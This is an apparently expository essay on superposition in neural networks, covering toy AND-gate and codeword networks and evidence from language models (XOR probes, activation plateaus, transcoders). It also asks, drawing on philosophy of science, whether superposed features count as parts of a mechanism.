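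Borobia and colleagues provide separate evidence that the loss function matters, from 400 small networks trained on one family of tasks. For each network, they calculated how many features can be active at once with every feature still detectable by a threshold on a linear reading. With fourth-power loss, the limit was about 4 active features in the narrowest networks and about 10 in the widest, which had 400 neurons. With squared error, at least one feature was undetectable even when it was the only one active, as would happen if the network had dropped that feature.

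Part of the success with fourth-power loss requires no learning, because an untrained random code can also hold several detectable features at once. The trained networks' limit was 42% higher than an untrained code's at the smallest width, but only 18% higher at the largest.

### The codewords

In the fourth-power network, the input weights cluster around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has a large weight. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and features share neurons, with each neuron belonging to 10 to 12 codewords.

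For example, suppose French has a codeword of six neurons and is the only active feature, with a value of 1. Those six neurons receive about 0.34 each and pass it on. The other 44 receive about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. If French is −1, the signs reverse, so the six codeword neurons output zero and the other 44 receive only about 0.02. The output therefore stays near zero, the correct value.

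The output weights nearly undo the input weights. They nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. The cosine similarity is 0.996, where 1 would mean the two were identical apart from scale. Since most codewords overlap little, the output weights read each feature mainly from its own codeword.

The output for an active feature is about 0.81 times the correct value, close to the 0.82 in the idealized calculation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the shortfall in the same way. Larger outputs would be more accurate for active features but would also increase the interference with all the inactive ones.

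They tested the codewords by editing the hidden layer. In the French example, they would take the six activations that French produces and put them on the six neurons of another feature's codeword. If that other feature is code, the output for code should then become the largest. They tried this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and it worked every time. In a version of the network that kept the random directions, it worked for 99.9% of pairs.

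The swap shows that the output depends on which neurons are active, not on the small differences between their activations. It doesn't by itself show that neurons are shared, because a network with one neuron for each of 50 features would also pass the test on those features. It also doesn't test what happens when several features are active at once. The evidence for sharing comes from the input weights, and the low error on every feature is evidence that sharing works.

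### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

A stricter test of an explanation is to build a network from it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the list of codewords and replaced all the weights using three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse that produces the outputs. They also tried codewords they designed themselves. The table gives each network's fourth-power loss as a multiple of the trained network's loss.

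| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Random network | 56 |
| 50 features served, 50 ignored | 28 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| The same, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Codewords of 5 neurons spread evenly over the neurons, overlaps reduced, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers for the input weights, trained output weights | 1.06 |
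| Trained codewords, separately fitted input weights, pseudoinverse outputs | 1.05 |

Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore comes from having short codewords at all, and much of the rest comes from spreading them evenly and keeping their overlaps small. The codewords that training found are no better than designed ones. This is consistent with the theory of Hänni and colleagues, which uses random sparse codes, although their proofs concern Boolean features and this network computes with continuous values.

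The remaining 13% comes from details that nobody has fully explained. The large input weights are not all equal, and making them equal harms performance. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But this can't be the whole reason, because the weights varied almost as much when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted them individually to a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The output weights also differ slightly from the pseudoinverse in ways that reduce the loss.

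It is also unclear whether the result extends to larger or deeper networks. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons spread its errors almost as evenly, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used codewords. All the networks have a single layer, so none has to pass superposed results to another layer or remove accumulated noise.

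Researchers can now use the repaired model to test methods that decompose a network's weights, which is why Braun and colleagues built the original. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it this way. A correct decomposition should find 100 components, each acting mainly through the 5 to 7 neurons of one codeword. Because the codewords are known, researchers can check which neurons a component uses as well as the function it appears to compute.

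## Evidence from language models

In the 100-ReLU task, researchers knew which functions the network had to compute. They don't know this for a language model, so they have to start by guessing which features the model holds and then test whether these function as features in the model.

### Probes that succeed on functions nobody needs

A probe is a read-off vector that researchers fit to labelled examples. Pairwise ANDs are readable even in untrained random layers, so a successful probe for "French and code" doesn't show that a language model uses this AND. A failed probe also proves little because, as Shi and colleagues note, the theorem about random layers doesn't guarantee that a probe learned from finite data will succeed.

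Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested whether a language model represents the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and fitted probes to its activations at the final full stop. One probe looked for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not", which the model has no obvious reason to compute. A probe can get 75% of cases right by answering yes whenever at least one of the two features is present, but Marks's probes were right nearly every time, on this XOR and on every other one in the post. Marks had set out to disprove Rohin Shah's suggestion that models represent such XORs, and conceded that Shah was right.

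As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model learned. Both single features were still readable, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. So training made the XOR readable, or at least much easier to read. This is consistent with the theorem on random layers, which concerns one wide layer that receives its features directly. In the shuffled model, information about "Alice" and "not" has to reach the full stop through many layers of scrambled attention, and the probe had 5,120 weights to fit from 2,400 statements.

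The finding may not be general. In the replies to Marks's post, one commenter tried a similar XOR on another model, using the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the single features were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe never got above 75%, though the commenter had low confidence in this result. According to another reply, XOR probe accuracy on the very small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Readers also noticed that some of Marks's control probes scored well below 50%, which should rarely happen when the test data are independent. The dataset was so small that holding out some of the statements left the rest skewed in the opposite direction. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that this problem went away.

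One commenter suggested that the XOR is a by-product of interference between features, and that the model never computes it as such. Suppose the vector for "Alice" is φ in statements without "not" and φ + δ in statements with it, because the two features compete for the same parts of the model. The small vector δ then appears exactly when both features are present. A probe can read their AND along δ and combine it with the two features to get the XOR.

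The XOR seems to be weak, as a by-product should be. "Not" and "Alice" appear in the first and third strongest directions of variation in the activations, but the XOR appears only from about the sixth onwards. Its weakness would also explain why probes often work on new kinds of data, which had puzzled Marks. If we fit a probe for "Alice" only on statements without "not", the XOR always has the same value as "Alice", so the probe uses both. In statements with "not", the XOR has the opposite value. If the model stored the two equally strongly, they would cancel out and the probe would do no better than chance. If the XOR is half as strong, the probe's margin only falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and it still gives the right answers.

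Marks's experiments don't test whether the model uses the XOR. That would require removing the XOR direction from the activations and checking whether the predictions change accordingly.

The evidence is stronger for functions that a model plausibly needs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect word pairs such as "social security", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. In early layers, individual neurons responded to many unrelated word pairs, but a small group of neurons together identified one pair. This looks like an AND of "the previous word is *social*" and "this word is *security*", computed with shared neurons. However, the researchers found these groups with probes, so the result is evidence that word pairs share neurons, but not that the model uses the groups.

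Features that researchers find without labels need controls too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction share a coherent theme about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron. They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

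Borobia and colleagues found a difference between trained and untrained models. They examined 40 published matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, and calculated how much interference the best linear reading would leave. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, while the published ones were between 0.6% and 20% above it. When the team trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess was at most 0.65% in all ten layers they compared. So the larger excess comes from what the model learned, not from the autoencoder method, and trained models don't arrange their features for the easiest possible linear reading, perhaps because related features get similar directions. These measurements of geometry don't show which directions the model uses.

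### Activations that resist small changes

Researchers can use theory to look for signs that a model uses features, without knowing the features in advance. A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove interference as it goes. From this, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) predicted in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that small changes to real activations should have almost no effect on the output, and that changes towards a feature's direction should have more effect than other changes.

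They tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2 by changing its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. They made the change near the start of the model and measured its effect at the end. The first prediction has held up well. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes how moving gradually from the activations of one text to those of another can have little effect for most of the way and then a large effect within a short stretch. The stretches with little effect are the plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that randomly initialised models have none. Plateaus appear during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them, and they become sharper in larger models.

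*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Lindsey's 2024 finding that removing an active feature did significantly more damage than doubling it, although both change the activations by the same amount. This also fits the idea of rounding, since a later layer that only checks whether the feature is present would respond this way. But many other layers would too, since a feature at twice its usual strength may add little new information.

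In the same paper, however, artificial activations made by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder did not have plateaus like those around real activations. If plateaus come from the model correcting errors in its features, a realistic sum of the right features should have one. Either the autoencoder's directions or the method of combining them missed something, or plateaus don't depend on features of this kind.

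### Whether feature directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the second prediction in a stricter form. A direction can have a large effect for many reasons, so they asked whether the model is more sensitive to candidate features than to *mixtures* of them. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google:

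1. Take the residual stream at layer 2, on the last token of a five-token text.
2. Turn this vector gradually towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed.
3. Measure how far the activations in the second-to-last layer move, and take the median over 30 texts.
4. Record the angle at which this movement passes a threshold. This is the edge of the plateau.

They repeated this for mixtures of two directions. Let u and v be the amounts of the two directions in the mixture, each in units of the amount that reaches the edge on its own. The edge then lies close to the curve

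|u|ᵖ + |v|ᵖ = 1

and the exponent p shows how the model treats mixtures. If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture reaches the edge at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. The limit is a square, where each direction has a threshold of its own and an even mixture has to be about 1.41 times as large.

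A response with an exponent of p = 2 can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions. In the triangle from the first section, for example, if such a response is equally strong along the French, code and bridge directions, it must be equally strong in every direction in the plane, so it can't distinguish the three features from other directions. This general limit doesn't apply to exponents above 2.

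The study compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls. The first kind, contrastive directions, are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second are directions found by MELBO, an existing method that searches for directions that change later layers as much as possible. The third are the most active entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The controls were the directions of greatest variation in the activations, average differences between unrelated texts, and random directions. The last column is calculated from the median.

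| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE entries | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | about 0 |
| Unrelated differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | about 0 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | about 0 |

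The contrastive result is the most convincing. It covers 318 pairs from 33 directions for languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender and wealth. The differences between unrelated texts are a good control because they come from the same calculation, applied to pairs of texts with no concept in common. The exponent also fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the contrastive directions towards random ones. For the contrastive directions, it stayed above 2 in five other models, and when they changed the layers, threshold, text source and response measure.

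The MELBO result is weaker because its interval overlaps with those of the controls and the search is biased toward a high exponent. A direction that changes later layers more than its neighbours do will, almost by definition, also change them more than its mixtures with another such direction do.

All of these effects are small. A model that strongly protected its features from interference might require mixtures to be much more than 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that 2.3 is probably an underestimate, because their candidates only approximate the model's real features. They support this with a toy network, devised by Vaintrob, that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 with the true feature directions, so an even mixture had to be about 12% to 15% larger. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 with directions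 that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. The language-model figures therefore fit two explanations equally well: the features could be strongly privileged but imprecisely located, or well located but only slightly privileged. The toy network is too different from a language model to decide between them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness unrelated to interference. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface, and the model might push stray activations back onto it instead of correcting features one by one. In either case, the model would still respond differently to the candidate directions than to the controls. But a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise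 behave like features.

The experiment also can't show where the correction happens. Gemma has 38 layers between the change and the measurement, and the exponent describes their combined effect. It doesn't show which neurons remove the interference, or whether the model computes more functions than it has neurons.

### Replacing layers with wider ones

Researchers can also build a decompressed version of a model and compare the two. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at a single point, whereas a *transcoder* imitates a step of the computation. It is a much wider layer, trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's blocks of neurons from the same input, with only a few units active at a time. Each unit ideally stands for one feature. This explicit decompression takes place in the transcoder, not in the original model.

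In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the blocks of neurons in a model with units of this kind. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added an error term (a vector) to each replaced layer's output so that it equaled the original's. They could then trace how each active unit contributes to later units and to the predicted word.

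The error terms guarantee that the replacement matches the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Without error terms, the paper's largest replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

Sparse autoencoders leave a lot out as well. Those that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The unexplained part may matter to a model's predictions. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving them equally far in a random direction.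 But models are fairly insensitive to random directions, and when *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a more realistic baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

Even a small error wouldn't show that the original computes in the same way as the copy. If we replaced the 1,000 shared neurons in Newgas's network for the universal AND task with the naive solution, which has a separate unit for each of the 4,950 pairs, the two would nearly agree when three inputs are active. With a fourth active input, the original's reading of a present pair drops by about a third, while the copy still gives 1. On ordinary inputs, the error term would contain the small fluctuations that come from sharing neurons. Training the copy better wouldn't remove them, because they result from how the original works and the copy has a separate unit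 for each pair.

A faithful copy of a model has to match the original on unusual inputs and after interventions, as well as on ordinary text. A useful test is to change a feature in the original model and check whether later activations change as the copy predicts. If they do, that supports the copy's connection between the feature and those activations, but it doesn't show that the original has a separate unit for that connection.

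Reading the copy's connections from its weights, without choosing a prompt, raises a further difficulty. The connection between two units in different layers is the dot product of the vector the first unit writes and the vector the second unit reads. In superposition, unrelated vectors overlap slightly, so almost every pair of units has some connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these accidental connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

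For example, suppose the residual stream has 4,000 dimensions and a unit can receive input from a million earlier ones. Only 20 of these connections have a function, each with a strength of 1. The others are accidental, with a typical strength of 0.016. The squared strengths of the useful connections add up to 20 and those of the accidental ones to about 250, so over 90% of the total is interference. On any one input, however, perhaps 100 earlier units are active, and their accidental contributions typically add up to only about 0.16.

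This is why tracing a single prompt can give a clear picture when a list of all the weights does not. The original model's layers also pass information through the crowded residual stream and have to work despite the same overlaps, so the accidental connections aren't just errors in the copy. Deleting them gives a simpler network that approximates the original model, which always runs with them present.

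### What is still missing in full-size models

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described the existing evidence for superposition in language models as indirect and the evidence for computation in superposition as purely theoretical. Their own experiment found a sign of error correction. No published study appears to have shown both that one layer of a full-size model computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons and that later layers use the results. Such a study would need a reliable list of the functions, and the available dictionaries are incomplete.

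Researchers could run a smaller test on word pairs without a complete list, because they know in advance what the model has to recognise. They could find the neurons that respond to "social security" and those that respond to another pair, move the first pair's activations onto the second pair's neurons, and check whether the model continues the text as if it had read the second pair. The same codeword swap worked in the 50-neuron network. If it also worked for more word pairs than the layer has neurons, with known groups of shared neurons, it would be much stronger evidence than any probe provides.

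## Whether a superposed feature is a part of the mechanism

Even if the word-pair swap worked in a language model, it would show only that the "social security" pattern affects the model's behaviour. The pattern could be a working part of the mechanism, a signal between parts, or just a convenient summary of what many neurons do together.

Philosophers of science have faced the same choice with cells and brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adopts a standard definition from them, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. The paper adds that neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't match any meaningful function, so the entities may have to be something else. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts any component involved in the computation from input to output as an entity. This doesn't settle whether superposed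 features are entities, because it is unclear whether they are components.

### What makes something a component

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to a nearly uniform temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days. If we write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix, with the cubicles grouped by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small bound.

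Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures change.

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguished two steps of explanation in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Decomposition divides a system's activity into simpler tasks, and localization finds the components that carry them out. A scientist can succeed at one step and fail at the other.

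*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) describes how such explanations often develop. Scientists may start with simple localization, which assigns a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. In complex localization, they divide the activity among several components that work in sequence, as Carl Wernicke did for language in 1874. If they then discover feedback between the components, they arrive at an integrated system.

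In Bechtel's account, the components of an integrated system still have their own tasks. His example is a model of macaque vision with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, in which some regions process colour and others process shape or movement. The first section used "integrated system" in a stronger sense, for a system whose functions nobody can assign to components one at a time. Such a system is closer to the interconnected networks that Bechtel and Richardson treat in a separate chapter. The explanation of those networks lies in how many simple components interact, and no component needs a recognisable task.

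Carl Craver's *mutual manipulability* criterion (2007) is meant to identify which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a given activity. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that a part belongs if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part. For example, blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks, but preventing the increase doesn't stop people from performing them, so Craver excludes it. An XOR that a probe can read from a language model, but that no later layer uses, would fail for the same reason.

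Critics objected that nobody can change an activity as a whole without also directly changing some of its parts, so experiments can't meet the standard that Craver had set for them. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, proposed a replacement. It treats the activity as a relation between an input and an output, and a component as something that lies causally between them. Three experimental results are together enough to identify a component:

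- Suppressing the component while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the component produces the output.
- When the input produces the output, the component is active.

The experiments must also involve the same kind of activity in the component, at similar strengths. Pushing a feature far beyond the strength it reaches on ordinary text would not meet this condition.

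### Damaging the AND layer

The layer that computes every pairwise AND with shared neurons is a good test case because we know all its weights. In the worked example, which has 1,000 input features, the French feature connects to about 1,000 of the 10,000 neurons and shares about 100 of them with the code feature. The superposed features are the 499,500 AND gates. French has its own input coordinate, but inside the layer it exists only as a pattern over the neurons it connects to.

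The table shows what happens, on average, to the readings of true ANDs if we remove neurons and leave the read-off vectors unchanged.

| Neurons removed | Gates disabled | Gates that lose about 10% | Gates that lose about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one neuron | 0 | 0 | 4,950 |
| 100 at random | 0 | 0 | 499,500 |
| The 100 that receive both French and code | 1 | 1,996 | 497,503 |
| 1,000 at random | 0 | 499,500 | 0 |
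| The 1,000 that receive French | 999 | 498,501 | 0 |

No set of neurons belongs to one gate alone, but a set can be indispensable to one gate while contributing only a little to each of the others. Removing the 100 neurons that compute French-and-code disables that gate and leaves the other true ANDs with readings of about 0.9 or more, well above the threshold of 1/2. Removing 100 random neurons disables no gate.

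Removing French's neurons disables French-and-dog but spares bridge-and-code, and removing bridge's neurons does the opposite. Neuropsychologists call a similar pattern a double dissociation and have often taken it as evidence of separate components. But the two sets share about 100 neurons. Bechtel cites a 1996 model that produced double dissociations within a single neural network, and accepts that the pattern alone doesn't establish separate pathways. He adds that such networks produce it because different parts do different work, which is also true here.

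Editing the weights can separate features more cleanly than removing neurons. If we set all of the French feature's input weights to zero, its 999 gates stop working and the others keep working, with less interference. If we instead connect French to the bridge feature's neurons, French text with code gives a reading of about 1 for bridge-and-code and only 0.1 for French-and-code.

However, no edit to the input weights can remove French-and-code without weakening other gates, because each connection from French to a neuron is also used in French's ANDs with about 98 other features. In Adler and Shavit's output channels, by contrast, each AND has its own codeword, and the weights are a sum with one term per AND, so subtracting one term removes one gate exactly. Whether a gate can be separated from the others therefore depends on how the layer is constructed, even when two layers compute the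 same ANDs in superposition.

### How far interference limits near-decomposability

Two gates that involve the same feature share about 10% of their neurons, and two unrelated gates share about 1%. If we count only overlaps above 15% as strong links, every gate is a subsystem by itself. But if we lower the limit to 5%, French-and-code is linked to French-and-dog, which is linked to dog-and-bridge, and links like these join all the gates into one subsystem.

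In Simon's chemical example, if we ignore bonds weaker than covalent ones, matter separates into molecules, which are larger than atoms but smaller than the whole. The AND layer has no natural intermediate units, such as a block for everything to do with French.

Weak links can also add up. One gate's overlaps with all the others total more than 5,000 times the number of neurons it uses. If all the gates were active at once, interference would overwhelm every reading. This doesn't happen on sparse inputs because only a few gates are active. For example, when three features are active, only three ANDs are true.

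On such inputs, the layer also has what Simon called aggregate dependence, because the reading of a pair with one active member depends on how many other features are active, but hardly at all on which ones. Interference therefore limits the gates' independence, but they remain separable. Over many layers, uncorrected errors would mix the features, as heat eventually evens out the temperatures of Simon's rooms, but a rounding step can keep restoring the separation.

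Simon also proposed the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. The AND layer satisfies this in an unusual way, because it has many overlaps, but on any one sparse input most have no effect.

The same weights that provide half a million AND gates on sparse inputs provide none on dense ones. With 100 features active besides the pair we read, a neuron receives about ten of them, so nearly every neuron is on. The expected reading is then about 9 if neither member of the pair is active, 10 if one is and 11 if both are. A threshold of 1/2 accepts every pair. Changing the threshold wouldn't restore the AND, because each active member raises the expected reading by the same amount, which means the layer is just adding the two features.

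Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example of this dependence on the inputs, in which one number stores two features. One feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1, so a decoder reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this decoder accounts for 99% of the variation in each. If each is present on half of them, it does no better than always guessing the average.

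Ordinary parts have operating ranges, so it shouldn't seem too odd that a network could gain or lose parts when its inputs change. An enzyme stops working at high temperatures, but it is still a component of a cell at normal ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the enzyme remains a distinct molecule even when it stops working. On dense inputs, we can still find a gate's 100 neurons in the weights, as the ones that receive both French and code, but the layer's behavior gives us no reason to group them.

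### Features as distributed parts

The AND layer's features can be read as parts of the mechanism, each spread over many neurons but able to be manipulated separately. The damage table and the codeword swap in the 50-neuron network both support this reading. A superposed feature may even meet Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement that a constituent be physically present, since its vector is one of the terms that add up to the activations.

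Parts can overlap heavily and still be separate, just as two committees can share members if each can meet, decide or dissolve without the other. Overlap becomes a problem only if it lets anything count as a part. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 2^10,000 subsets, and a theory that counted them all as parts would be uninformative. Requiring a part to have selective effects limits what counts, because removing almost any random set of 100 neurons disables no gate.

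The two features in one number are a harder case. Removing the number removes both features, but setting negative values to zero and leaving positive values alone would remove only one. If the test is whether we can manipulate the features separately, it has to include editing values as well as removing neurons.

A more serious objection is that manipulability is too easy to satisfy. Increasing French and dog together also changes the layer's outputs, but few people would call "French plus dog" a part. Craver's criterion doesn't exclude it. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises the criterion as requiring a component to be both a part of the system and mutually manipulable with the whole, so the criterion assumes we already know what the parts are. The 2021 version doesn't help either. Baumgartner and Casini point out that it identifies components but can't rule anything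 out.

We could prefer the manipulations with the narrowest effects. Removing French affects 999 gates, while removing both French and dog affects 1,997, and larger mixtures affect more. This criterion picks out the individual features in the worked example, but only because we already have the list of gates, which nobody has for a language model.

### Operations as parts and features as signals

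On another reading, the operations are the parts and the features are what passes between them. This avoids calling the French feature's value a part, which would be odd because the value is a quantity.

Bechtel discusses the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Its arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage uses their angle to start closing the steam valve. The arms are components, and their angle carries information about the engine's speed. A feature's value is more like the angle than the arms. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, also allow for this distinction, since they list a mechanism's component parts separately from its component operations.

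The three experiments of Craver and colleagues somewhat favour the gates as components. When the input is French text with code and the output is a positive answer for French-and-code, the 100 neurons behind the gate meet all three conditions, since removing them prevents the output, switching them on produces it, and they are active whenever the input produces it. The pattern for French meets the second condition only if code is already active. French could still be a component, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

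Removing a single neuron lowers the reading for French-and-code from 1 to 0.99, so the answer stays the same. Baumgartner and Casini report a similar case that Craver and colleagues discuss. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of blood plasma alone, so removing one has no effect even though both are components. Removing the neuron therefore leaves open whether it is a component.

Small networks packed into a larger one are the best case for treating operations as parts. Subtracting one small network's term from the large weight matrix removes that network completely and leaves the others intact. But we can identify those terms only because someone built the matrix from them.

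The universal AND layer fits this reading less well. Its weights contain no separate term for each gate, and its neurons only count active features. An AND is complete only when a later layer averages the right neurons, so if no later layer reads French-and-dog, the network never carries out that operation. The layer would then have only as many gates as later layers read, perhaps 1,000 instead of 499,500.

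Part of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. A node in a circuit can be an operation, while the value along a direction is a signal. Someone who says features are parts of the mechanism and someone who says they pass between parts may both be right, because they may be using the word for different things.

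### The layer as an undivided whole

According to a more sceptical reading, the layer is an interconnected network whose only parts are neurons, and features belong to our description of what the neurons do together. Describing the layer in terms of neurons is complete, and shorter than describing it in terms of ANDs, since each neuron counts the active features in its subset beyond the first.

Decomposition divides a system's work into tasks, and localization assigns those tasks to its parts. We can divide the layer's work into 10,000 counting tasks and assign each to exactly one neuron, or divide it into 499,500 ANDs, which we can assign only to overlapping groups of neurons. Bechtel warns against choosing the tasks in advance and then expecting the system to be organised around them. The parts of the Watt governor, for example, don't correspond to the steps of a computer program that would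 do the same job.

A sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes every AND readable, but it is implausible that filling a matrix with random numbers creates half a million working parts. Damage to a random layer is also much less selective than damage to the sparse layer, because every gate uses all the neurons. Removing the roughly 5,000 neurons to which French and code have weights of the same sign disables French-and-code, but it also cuts the readings of other true ANDs to about half their usual value, which puts many of them below the threshold. The layer that Newgas trained is similarly dense, so the selective damage in the sparse layer may be a poor guide to trained networks.

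This is a good argument against treating every readable AND as a part, but it doesn't show that networks have no parts above the level of neurons. Bechtel makes a similar point against the psychologist Guy van Orden, who contrasted fully isolated processing streams with completely interconnected systems and overlooked the cases in between. Bechtel also says that an explanation of the Watt governor needs an extra step connecting what the parts do to what the engine needs. If later layers use French-and-code, the corresponding step in explaining the network has to mention that AND. A list of 10,000 counts would correctly predict the output but would not explain why the network responds to French text with code but not to other French text.

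*Getting over Atomism*, by the philosopher Daniel Burnston, proposes contextualism as an alternative to both atomism and holism about functional decomposition. In the AND layer, this would mean that a neuron can have different functions in different contexts. On a French text that contains code, a neuron in both codewords contributes to French-and-code, and on another text the same neuron contributes to bridge-and-dog. The neurons remain parts, and we can assign them functions as long as we say which features are active.

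The sceptical reading also raises a worry about method, because a sparse autoencoder will describe the activations as a sparse sum of directions whether or not the network is organised that way. Simon had a similar doubt about hierarchy. He couldn't decide how much we understand the world because it is hierarchical, and how much it only looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations, and it leaves open whether better ones could divide networks "at their joints".

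### Whether interventions can choose between the readings

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, all four meanings of "feature" refer to internal units that researchers can intervene on. This might suggest that enough interventions would reveal the true units.

Causal abstraction is a formal way to make this comparison. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that links each of its variables to some aspect of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives an output that matches the result of making the corresponding change in the network. To test this, researchers often copy the relevant part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

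Such tests can't always distinguish between algorithms. Suppose a network answers whether a text is in French and contains code, and two algorithms might describe it:

- **Algorithm A** stores "French" and "code" and answers yes if both are true.
- **Algorithm B** stores "at least one of them" and "exactly one of them". It answers yes if there is at least one but not exactly one.

Algorithms A and B both give the right answer on every text. If we change Algorithm B's "exactly one" from true to false for a French text without code, its answer becomes yes. We make the corresponding change in the network by replacing its activations with those for a French text with code, and the network's answer also becomes yes. In Algorithm A, the same edit switches code on, and the predicted answer is also yes.

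Algorithm B also allows "exactly one" to be true while "at least one" is false, a combination that no text can produce. Algorithm B then outputs "no", and the map can assign this combination to any activations for which the network also outputs "no". Therefore, no experiment of this kind can provide evidence against Algorithm B.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the much more general result that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also matched randomly initialised language models perfectly to an algorithm for a language task that the models couldn't do. With so much freedom, the map itself performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

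Requiring the map to be linear would exclude Algorithm B if the network stores French and code along fixed directions. Switching code on then always adds the same vector, whether or not French is active. Switching off "exactly one" means adding the code vector to a French text but the French vector to a text with code, so no single vector works for both. However, this relies on an assumption about how the network stores information, which the experiments don't test. Even with linear maps, two descriptions can fit equally well, as in the triangle, where reading French and code is the same as reading bridge with a negative sign.

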